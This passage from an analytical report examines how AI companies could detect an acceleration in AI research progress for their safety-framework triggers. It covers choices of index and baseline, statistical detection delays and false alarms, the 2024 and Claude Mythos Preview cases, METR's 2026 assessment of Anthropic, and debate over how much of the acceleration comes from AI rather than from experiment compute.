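| Models without reasoning | 6 | 2.3 | 12 |
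| One straight line through the frontier, fitted in 2025 | About 13 | 1.1 | 26 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.0 | 28 |
| Calendar year 2024 | 16.5 | 0.8 | 33 |
| Anthropic's 35-fold estimate for 2018–2024, converted to points | About 23 | 0.6 | 46 |

The second and last rows are approximate, because the second converts the rate in Ho and colleagues to today's scale and the last uses the exchange rate from Cunningham and colleagues. The last row is also odd because it is faster than either trend that Epoch AI has measured. Anthropic's 35-fold estimate was probably too high, which would have made its old threshold harder to reach than a doubling.

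OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, which is awkward because the first reasoning models arrived that year and brought a one-off jump on top of the faster trend. The best score rose 16.5 points in 2024, from 126.2 to 142.7, but only 12.4 points in 2025, so progress in 2025 slowed down relative to this baseline.

Time horizons have the same ambiguity. If the doubling time is 3.5 months today, the acceleration factor is 2 relative to the older doubling time of seven months and 1 relative to the pace of the past two years. A trigger set at 2 has already fired under the first baseline. Under the second, it would fire only when the doubling time fell to 1.75 months, at which the horizon would grow more than a hundredfold in a year.

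Anthropic's rule of taking the fastest sustained rate gives the stricter baseline. This makes sense because a company that had used the slow years before reasoning models would have declared a doubling in 2025, before AI was doing much of the research. But the fast years may themselves include some AI acceleration. The pace of 14 points a year comes from a period that starts when AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code and ends when it wrote most of it. Anthropic excludes rates with significant AI contributions, but it doesn't say when contributions became significant.

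It also does not define the three model generations over which the earlier rate must have held. They could be Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5, which span 29 months, or Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which span 16 weeks. A lucky run of fast progress could easily last 16 weeks and set a baseline that is very hard to double.

The baseline period has to have a fixed end, because a trigger whose baseline moves forward each year can miss sustained acceleration. If the rate of progress rises by 40% every year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but after three years it is 2.7 times as high.

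#### One company or the whole industry

Companies can also accelerate at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the industry's 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. On this account, Anthropic's models showed no break then, and their pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two accelerations did not compound to make the frontier four times as fast. An industry baseline can thus hide an acceleration at a single company, while a company's own baseline can show a change that its rival underwent a year earlier.

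Measured acceleration depends on when the baseline starts and which companies' models are counted. METR's assessment of Anthropic used a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's best public index score rose at 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.7 times the earlier pace if the baseline starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and 2.6 times if it starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's acceleration factor falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

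### The tilt towards programming and mathematics

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. It found strong evidence in its general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, but none in the fourth measure, which was built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for conditions like these. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

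The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, partly because computers can check the answers, which provides an automatic training signal. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks for AI research also focus on software engineering and mostly leave out generating research ideas and choosing among them.

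The same company could look faster or slower depending on which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows such differences by recalculating each model's capability from the benchmarks of one field, while keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index.

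Giving some extra weight to code is useful for a trigger aimed at automated research, because programming is a large part of that research, but it is a problem for Anthropic's threshold, which refers to aggregate capabilities. A company that moves its training effort from writing and images to code could double its pace on a code-heavy index while its models as a whole improved no faster than before. Requiring the same acceleration in a field that the company has not singled out for training would prevent this false alarm, but it would also delay the trigger if AI becomes good at research before everything else.

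## Detecting acceleration from a handful of model releases

Once a company has chosen a scale and a baseline, it still has to estimate the current rate of progress, usually from a few releases that each land somewhat above or below the trend by chance. Two months after a speed-up, it may have only one new model to measure. A rate trigger therefore lags mainly because the company has to wait for enough models to tell a faster trend from luck.

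### How long a faster trend takes to show

The usual method is to fit a straight line through the scores. The slope of the line is the estimated rate, and its standard error is the typical distance between that estimate and the true rate. If the scores scatter around the line by σ (sigma) points, and n releases come at equal intervals of d years, then

standard error = (σ / d) × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1)))

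Suppose a company's models improve by 15 index points a year. It releases one every two months, and the scores scatter by 2.5 points, so σ / d is 15 points a year. The standard error is then 10.6 points a year with three releases, 4.7 with five and 1.7 with ten. Doubling the number of releases cuts the error by almost two thirds, because the releases also span a longer period.

The company also has to choose how often its test may be wrong. At the 5% significance level, the test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where the pace has not changed. With 80% power, it detects a real change of a given size four times in five. Both conditions hold if the change in the rate is at least 2.8 standard errors. A doubled rate is a change of 15 points a year, so the standard error has to be below 5.4 points a year. That takes at least five releases. If the first comes on the day the pace changes, the fifth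 comes eight months later.

| Acceleration factor | Releases needed | Detection delay | Progress during the delay | Of which extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11 | 20 months | 2.2 baseline-years | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 14 months | 1.8 baseline-years | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 months | 1.3 baseline-years | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 months | 1.0 baseline-years | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 months | 0.8 baseline-years | 0.7 |

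The last column hardly changes because a smaller acceleration takes longer to detect but adds less each month. In every case, the company is six to eight months ahead of the old trend by the time its test detects the acceleration. The bottom row is optimistic because a line always passes exactly through two points, so the company would have to know the scatter from earlier models.

These delays assume that the company knows its baseline rate exactly. If it estimated the baseline from ten earlier releases, the estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points a year. Five new releases are still enough to detect a doubling of the rate. But the power to detect a 1.3-fold acceleration never exceeds 78%, however long the company waits, because new releases don't reduce the uncertainty about the baseline.

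The scatter of 2.5 points may be too high for the industry as a whole. By the same measure, the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data scatter only about 1.2 points around their trend line. With that figure, the delay would be four months for a doubling and a year for a factor of 1.3. One company's models could well scatter more than a series of record-setters only.

A single model provides much less evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI also calculated a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, the day of the last record in the data, a model exactly on the new, faster line would have stayed inside the band until mid-November, five months later.

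The slope test uses only how steeply the new scores rise. A quicker test also uses how far they are above the old line, but it assumes that progress never jumps. Under that assumption, the company can detect a doubling of the pace after six months and a 1.3-fold acceleration after twelve. If one model instead brought a jump of six points and the pace afterwards was the same as before, then after six months the quicker test would estimate a rate of about 30 points a year, which is double the baseline.

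### Checking every new release

The 5% level is meant for a test run once, but a trigger has to run repeatedly, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Half of the errors at the 5% level are false reports of a slowdown, so a single check wrongly reports an acceleration 2.5% of the time. With six independent checks a year, the chance of at least one false report of acceleration would be 14%.

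Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a detection rule on simulated data. They generated 600 models over ten years, made progress speed up at a chosen date, and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. The rule reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months, much sooner than in the invented case above, partly because the simulation has 60 models a year instead of six. In simulations without acceleration, the rule still reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

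With so many false alarms, a report of acceleration is weak evidence by itself. If the chance that progress has really accelerated is one in ten, and the rule detects nine out of ten real cases, a report raises the chance to only about 21%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the rule as a prompt for further investigation. Noise mattered most in their simulations. Raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of 4 implied by the formula for the standard error. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

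They suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrive one at a time. Its standard tool for detecting a change is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. The invented company expects a gain of 2.5 points per release at its old pace and 5 points at double the pace. After each release, it adds the gain to a running sum and subtracts 3.75, the midpoint of those two gains. If the sum falls below zero, the company resets it to zero so that earlier slow progress does not offset a recent speedup. The test indicates an acceleration when the sum passes a set limit.

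Suppose the gains are 2, 5, 1, 6, 4, 7 and 5 points, and the pace doubled after the third. After each gain, the sum is 0, 1.25, 0, 2.25, 2.5, 5.75 and 7. With a limit of 6, the test fires at the last gain, eight months after the change. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The table gives averages from a standard approximation.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a doubled rate |
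|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 years | 9 months |
| 9 | 7 years | 14 months |
| 15 | 27 years | 23 months |

A score that is high by chance makes the next gain look smaller, so random errors partly cancel. The approximation ignores this by treating the gains as independent, which makes both columns somewhat pessimistic.

No cleverer rule avoids the trade-off. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest delay that any rule can guarantee on average is about

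delay = ln(time between false alarms) / I

where both times are counted in releases and I is the information that one release gives about the change. Page's test achieves this delay. For normally distributed gains, I is the square of the extra gain divided by twice the variance, or 0.25 for a doubling in the invented case. Making false alarms ten times rarer then costs about nine more releases, or a year and a half. For a fivefold rate, I is 16 times as large and the same improvement costs about a month.

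If the response is as mild as Anthropic's, one false alarm every three years seems acceptable to keep the detection delay to nine months. A company that has promised to halt would probably want a higher limit to reduce false alarms, but it would then detect a doubling more than a year after it began. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has specified a false-alarm rate for its threshold.

### What "three model generations" and "several months" amount to

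The precision of a rate estimated from three models depends almost entirely on how far apart in time the models are. The three model generations in Anthropic's baseline could span 29 months or only 16 weeks, depending on which models count. With a scatter of 2.5 points, the standard error of the rate is 1.5 points a year over 29 months and 11 points a year over 16 weeks.

Anthropic's choice of the fastest such rate makes this worse, because chance is likely to have inflated the highest estimate. Suppose the invented company divides two years of steady progress into four stretches of three releases each. The true rate is 15 points a year throughout, but the fastest of the four estimates will on average be about 26, so a later rate would have to reach 52 to count as a doubling. A minimum length in months for each stretch would prevent this much better than a minimum number of generations.

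OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold rate of progress for "several months". If the baseline is 15 points a year, and a new model generation arrives every four weeks at the fivefold rate, three months of data would be enough to show that progress has sped up a great deal, but the 95% interval for the acceleration factor would still run from about 3 to 7. Waiting five and a half months would narrow the interval to 4.2 to 5.8, which is a useful gain, but the data would still not show whether the true factor is above or below 5.

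Showing that the acceleration factor is no longer 1 is easier than showing that it is at least 2. If the true factor is exactly 2, the estimate will be below 2 half of the time, no matter how many models the company has measured. The same problem arises at any other threshold. A rule can fire when the central estimate reaches the threshold, when the lower end of the uncertainty interval does, or when the upper end does, and these dates could be many months apart.

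### Looking for the 2024 acceleration afterwards

The acceleration of 2024 is the best real example because analysts have had two years of later data on it. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of the four measures and found an acceleration in all of them except WeirdML. The simplest curve was a single straight line. Others had a bend or curved steadily upward, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

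Curves with more free parameters nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to the early releases only and measured its prediction error on the releases of the following six months. Then it added one release to the fitting data and repeated the procedure. For the curve with a bend, Epoch AI used a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to decide whether the data justified a bend and, if so, where.

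On the three measures that sped up, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This is weak evidence of a steady pace, because WeirdML's short record gives a poor estimate of the old slope.

Epoch AI also left out one release at a time to check whether a different curve would then do best. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well as the winning curve on individual measures. The study therefore shows an acceleration but can't determine the growth rate. That matters for a trigger because two straight lines imply that the acceleration is over, while a hyperbola implies that most of it is still to come.

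Different analyses also give different dates and sizes for what is probably the same event.

| Analysis | Start of the acceleration | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, line with one bend | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, index extended back to December 2021 | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines for reasoning models | September 2024 | 2.3 |
| METR time horizon, as analysed by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 |

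A trigger set at 2 would have fired in only one of these analyses. Ho and colleagues had set their own threshold at 2, and their result fell just short. In the second analysis, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after, and warned that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. All four analyses were done in hindsight. The two-line fit in particular relies on knowing that reasoning models were different, which a rule running in September 2024 would have had to detect.

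Still, there was an early sign in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, which was 8.4 points above the trend for older models and well outside the trend's 90% band. But one model could not show whether the pace of progress had changed. In Epoch AI's later fit, reasoning models began with a one-off jump of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, in addition to the steeper slope. At the end of 2024, the jump would have been much easier to see than the change in slope.

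### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step or a change of slope?

This question came up again on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd reads the gain on Anthropic's AECI as about six months of progress in two months.

Anthropic checked for acceleration with a slope ratio, which the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depended heavily on where Anthropic split the trend. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The period after the Opus 4.6 split contains little besides Mythos Preview. With a scatter of 2.5 points, a slope through two models released two months apart has a standard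 error of 21 points a year, so the 4.28 ratio carries very little information about the lasting pace.

Other measures showed a smaller jump or none. An outside conversion that Todd cites puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public index, which may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line is at about 159.5 for that date, so the model was close to the industry-wide trend. *How good is Mythos?* finds the model slightly ahead of the trend on a simulated hacking exercise from the UK AI Security Institute, again with only a handful of data points. In that exercise, Mythos Preview completed almost exactly as many steps on average as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

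Todd considers several explanations, which lead to different expectations for the next models. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. The company could also have done an unusually large training run (the model costs about five times as much to use), which brings later progress forward but can't be repeated every few months. Or the pace of progress could have increased permanently, either because models were learning general skills for long tasks or because AI was speeding up the research. Todd finds the first three explanations the most plausible, and suggests checking whether the next one or two big releases are also above the trend.

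One or two releases would rule out a fluke more easily than a step. The table shows how many points above the old line a company's best new model should score in each case. The baseline is 15 points a year, and the first reading in the first two cases is six points above the line.

| Months since the last model on the old trend | Fluke | One-off step | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
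| 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 15 |

At four and six months, a step and a doubled pace predict scores within 1.5 points of each other, which is less than the scatter of a single model. The predictions differ clearly only towards the end of the year. A real change can also combine a step with a steeper slope, as in 2024, and separating the two takes even longer.

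The next release did little to show whether Mythos Preview's jump was a fluke, a step, or an acceleration. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it only one point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence for a fluke or a step, because Opus 4.7 is probably a much smaller model, and nine days are too short for Mythos Preview to have sped up the research behind it. The slope ratio left out Opus 4.7 because it did not set a new record at Anthropic.

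By November, there was more evidence. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. But METR also included unreleased models when it estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and those models lie further above the old trend line than a single jump would put them. Including them raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

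That evidence rules out a step alone, but not a step together with a smaller change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points well. The ratio was 1.69 when the fit allowed ten weeks before the new model could affect research. The models other than Mythos rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of those rates cannot last. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from the outputs of the larger ones.

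dprkay made these informal fits with Claude's help and allows that the whole pattern could be noise. Still, they support some lasting acceleration considerably more strongly than they support a factor of 2. dprkay thinks the pace had roughly doubled by November but was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of the year.

A rule therefore has to specify how it treats a jump. Suppose the invented company's index jumps by six points once and otherwise keeps rising by 15 points a year. The acceleration factor is 3.4 when measured over the two months around the jump, 1.4 over a full year, and 1 again in the following year. A rule that averages over a year would ignore the jump, which is right if the aim is to catch feedback that keeps building. If the new abilities are dangerous in themselves, a level trigger is better, because it doesn't matter whether the company will repeat the jump.

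### What more frequent measurement can and cannot add

Measuring more models shortens the delay only modestly. If the invented company released a model every month instead of every two months, it would detect a doubling after seven months instead of eight, and a 1.3-fold acceleration after 16 months instead of 20. Extra models within the same period reduce the effect of scatter, but a longer period also gives the two trends time to diverge.

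Models released very close together can give a misleading estimate of the rate of progress. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A line through those two scores would rise by more than 140 points a year, ten times the industry's trend. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.

Testing each model more often reduces only test error. Suppose the 2.5 points of scatter combine 1.5 points of test error with 2 points of real variation in the models around the trend. (Independent errors add as squares, and 1.5² + 2² = 2.5².) Perfect tests would remove the 1.5 points, which would lower the standard error of the rate after five releases from 4.7 to 3.8 points a year. The company would still need four or five releases to detect a doubling.

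Training checkpoints, the versions of a model that a company saves while training it, have a similar limitation. A hundred checkpoints from one training run share that run's data, model size and random variation, so they amount to far fewer than a hundred independent measurements. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. He or she thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to.

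Scores also rise during a training run as the model learns, so a company that mixed early and late checkpoints could create a false acceleration or hide a real one. Checkpoints are more useful for comparing different runs at the same stage. If this year's run reaches a given score with a third of the computation that last year's run needed, the company has some evidence of software progress before the new model or a competitor's is released.

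Unreleased models have a clearer advantage, because they can show a change before the public sees it. But the company has to date all its models in the same way. Suppose its models are usually finished two months before release, and its chart uses release dates. If it adds its newest unreleased model under today's date, that model will appear about 2.5 points above the trend because it is plotted two months earlier than the others would be. As the last of five points, it would raise the estimated rate from 15 to 18 points a year, an apparent acceleration by a factor of 1.2 even though the pace hasn't changed. Dating every model by the day it was finished, including those in the baseline, removes the error, but outsiders can do this only if the company tells them the dates.

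## Measuring acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 and finding its cause

The most thorough attempt so far to measure an acceleration factor is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and it also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its estimate of the acceleration factor rests largely on a chart that anyone can inspect. However, readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement about the cause, because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence.

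### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed staffing figures, staff surveys and records of how much the company used its own AI. METR's list of the other data, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from pre-training and from reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for good answers), the training compute used for each, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

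Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. The scores are therefore Anthropic's own. METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and avoids the false acceleration that mixed dates can create.

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions.

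Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including estimates of software progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

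Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than the public one. METR certainly has more evidence than it published, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about them. So the redacted evidence probably doesn't contain one decisive number.

### An acceleration factor of 1.9

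METR's main measure is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as in the baseline period, which starts in March 2024. dprkay puts the newer trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced the acceleration. But the interval also includes 2, and the central estimate is slightly below 2, so the AECI is not enough to establish that the pace has doubled. METR also considered the redacted evidence, and its overall judgement is that Anthropic is likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to Brinsa. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

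The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a method. Alternative choices give central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Outsiders can't judge how reasonable each alternative is without the unreleased models' scores and the details of how Anthropic fits its index.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. A hypothetical example shows how the same data can produce two such different figures. Suppose Anthropic and its best rival are level in March 2024. By October 2025 the rival is four points ahead, and a year later Anthropic leads.

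| | Gain, March 2024 to October 2025 | Gain, October 2025 to October 2026 | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 points (15 a year) | 29 points | 1.9 |
| Best model from either company | 28 points (18 a year) | 25 points | 1.4 |

The rival's lead makes earlier progress look faster. It also makes recent progress look slower, because Anthropic spends part of its fast year catching up. A lead of only four points is enough to lower the measured acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4.

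METR offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that the AECI may have underrated Anthropic's 2025 models. If so, part of the rival's lead was measurement error, Anthropic's baseline was steeper than it appeared, and the true factor is nearer 1.4. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In that case, the rivals' scores overstate their models' ability, the lead was smaller than it looked, and Anthropic's own 1.9 is the better estimate.

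The lead could also have been real. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. If so, both figures are correct. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled, and the industry's rose by less because part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. A company's trigger should use the higher figure if it is meant to detect feedback inside that company. The lower figure is more relevant to a government that wants to know how quickly the most capable AI is improving.

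Two other limits apply to all these estimates. The AECI covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far its findings extend to real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores, on which the current rate depends, are the least certain.

The assessment is not encouraging about how fast a rate trigger can work. The acceleration began around October 2025, and METR reported it thirteen months later, after about two baseline-years of progress. The delay would have been shorter if someone had been looking from the start, and Anthropic did publish earlier estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. But at a company moving at double speed, eleven weeks of assessment work alone span about five months of baseline progress.

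### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

A rate trigger that ignores the cause of acceleration would also fire if Anthropic had just bought enough chips. Acceleration from buying chips isn't self-reinforcing, and it ends when the money or the chip supply runs out. Someone therefore has to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. With a factor of 1.9, Anthropic gains 0.9 extra baseline-years each year. If 80% of that comes from AI, AI adds about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. The factor without AI would then be about 1.2, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and Cotra thinks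 the company had already crossed it.

The 80% applies only to the acceleration in autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, interprets this to mean that a mix of factors started the acceleration and AI is now the main reason it continues. Anthropic redacted the reasons for METR's conclusion.

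METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. So if AI is causing most of the acceleration, it is doing so mainly by making human researchers faster. It would have to speed them up a lot, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress. In an earlier post, *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, so METR's finding was well above at least one informed forecast.

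#### Training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the easiest rival cause to exclude because it would have required such a large change. In Anthropic's own example, training compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year. For training compute alone to bring the pace to 1.9 times the baseline, it would have had to grow about 22-fold in the year. METR saw the company's figures for training compute and could hardly have missed a change of that size.

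A single large training run is harder to rule out. dprkay first read METR's statement as ruling out a jump caused by the size of Claude Mythos Preview, then noticed that it may mean only that training compute did not start growing faster over the period as a whole. Anthropic could have stayed on its old trend on average by training Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less compute than the trend allowed and Mythos Preview with the full amount. Much of the difference between Mythos Preview and the models around it would then come from compute but look like a leap in software. The later unreleased models make it unlikely that such a jump explains all of the acceleration, but it could inflate the factor.

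#### Reinforcement learning and hiring

nostalgebraist proposes a cause that would leave total training compute unchanged. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a large scale, and perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the acceleration of 2024, since the agents of that time were too weak.

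This explanation fits METR's remark about late 2025 fairly well. The industry's faster pace after September 2024 held for nearly two years, and AI did little of the research for much of that time. This weakens the argument that AI is the current cause because a one-off change in method should have worn off after a year. But Anthropic's acceleration came exactly when Claude was taking over most of the company's coding, while OpenAI's did not coincide with a similar shift. The timing is compatible with both causes, and they may well have worked together.

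Some of Anthropic's staff pointed to other causes. By dprkay's count, METR quotes eleven researchers. Two of them mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. A third, researcher L, preferred an explanation that METR describes only as a non-AI factor, because Anthropic redacted the factor's name. Hiring contributes to an acceleration only if staff numbers grew faster than during the baseline period, since the baseline pace already includes the effect of steady growth. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but doesn't know whether that is faster than before.

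### Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute

METR's statement about chips concerns training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in this experiment compute is included.

The argument starts from a formula that Greenblatt used in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

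software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is combined human and AI research labour, and E is experiment compute. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold (2^0.55), because the additional ideas have to be tested on the same chips.

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. Each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. In this formula, the benefit of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until experiment compute has also tripled, which restores the original ratio. Progress is then three times as fast. AI directly contributes a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.83, and the added experiment compute contributes 3^0.45, or 1.64. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the acceleration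 and compute for 45%, regardless of the size of the initial productivity gain.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. That leaves 44% of the acceleration attributed to AI, 36% to experiment compute, and 20% to other causes. The table shows the two accounts in extra baseline-years of progress per year, out of a total of 0.9.

| Source of the extra progress | METR | Tadepalli |
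|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| More experiment compute | Not separated | 0.32 |
| Everything else | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Interviews in METR's report give the argument some support. One researcher said that code no longer limited the work and that only ideas and compute did. Others described trying many more experiments at once. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the coming twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to assign more chips to them.

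The required researcher uplift also depends on whether experiment compute grows with researchers' productivity. If the pace of software progress must triple for the pace of overall progress to double, researchers must be about 7.4 times as productive if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only three times as productive if it grows in step with their productivity.

### How well the argument holds up

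Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, and instead derives the 36% from what a company in Anthropic's position ought to have done. Applying that figure to what Anthropic did requires several assumptions.

Tadepalli concedes that the cost of extra compute probably isn't constant. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and both options get more expensive as it adds compute. It would then add less compute, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI. The same model gives the following shares for AI at different costs.

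| Cost of the next chip after each doubling of experiment compute | AI's share of what AI and compute explain together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 15% higher | 63% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli stresses the bottom of this range, where the cost has to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share of the combined part to reach 80%, which does seem steep. But the claim that AI's share is below half fails if the cost rises by only about 15% with each doubling. Anthropic's revenue was growing roughly tenfold a year, so taking chips from customers may have become considerably more expensive.

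If ideas and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, as the interviews suggest, compute matters more. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. If that figure also refers to the combined part, AI could still account for up to 60% of the whole acceleration.

The result also depends on a growing research budget. With this formula, a company with a fixed budget for staff and chips always spends 45% of it on chips, however productive its staff become, so AI would lead to no extra experiment compute. Anthropic's budget was surely not fixed. But if it grew mainly because customers were paying more, experiment compute would have grown even without AI's help in research. The extra compute would then be a separate cause, which METR should perhaps have found among the remaining 20%.

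AI's share of the combined part would also be larger if Anthropic had reassigned its chips too slowly, but for that share to reach 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be shocked by that, because leading companies argue constantly about who gets the chips. A larger exponent for labour would raise AI's share too, but it would have to be around 0.9. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on experiment compute. If they spend on each according to its usefulness, the exponent should be below 0.5, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be below 40%.

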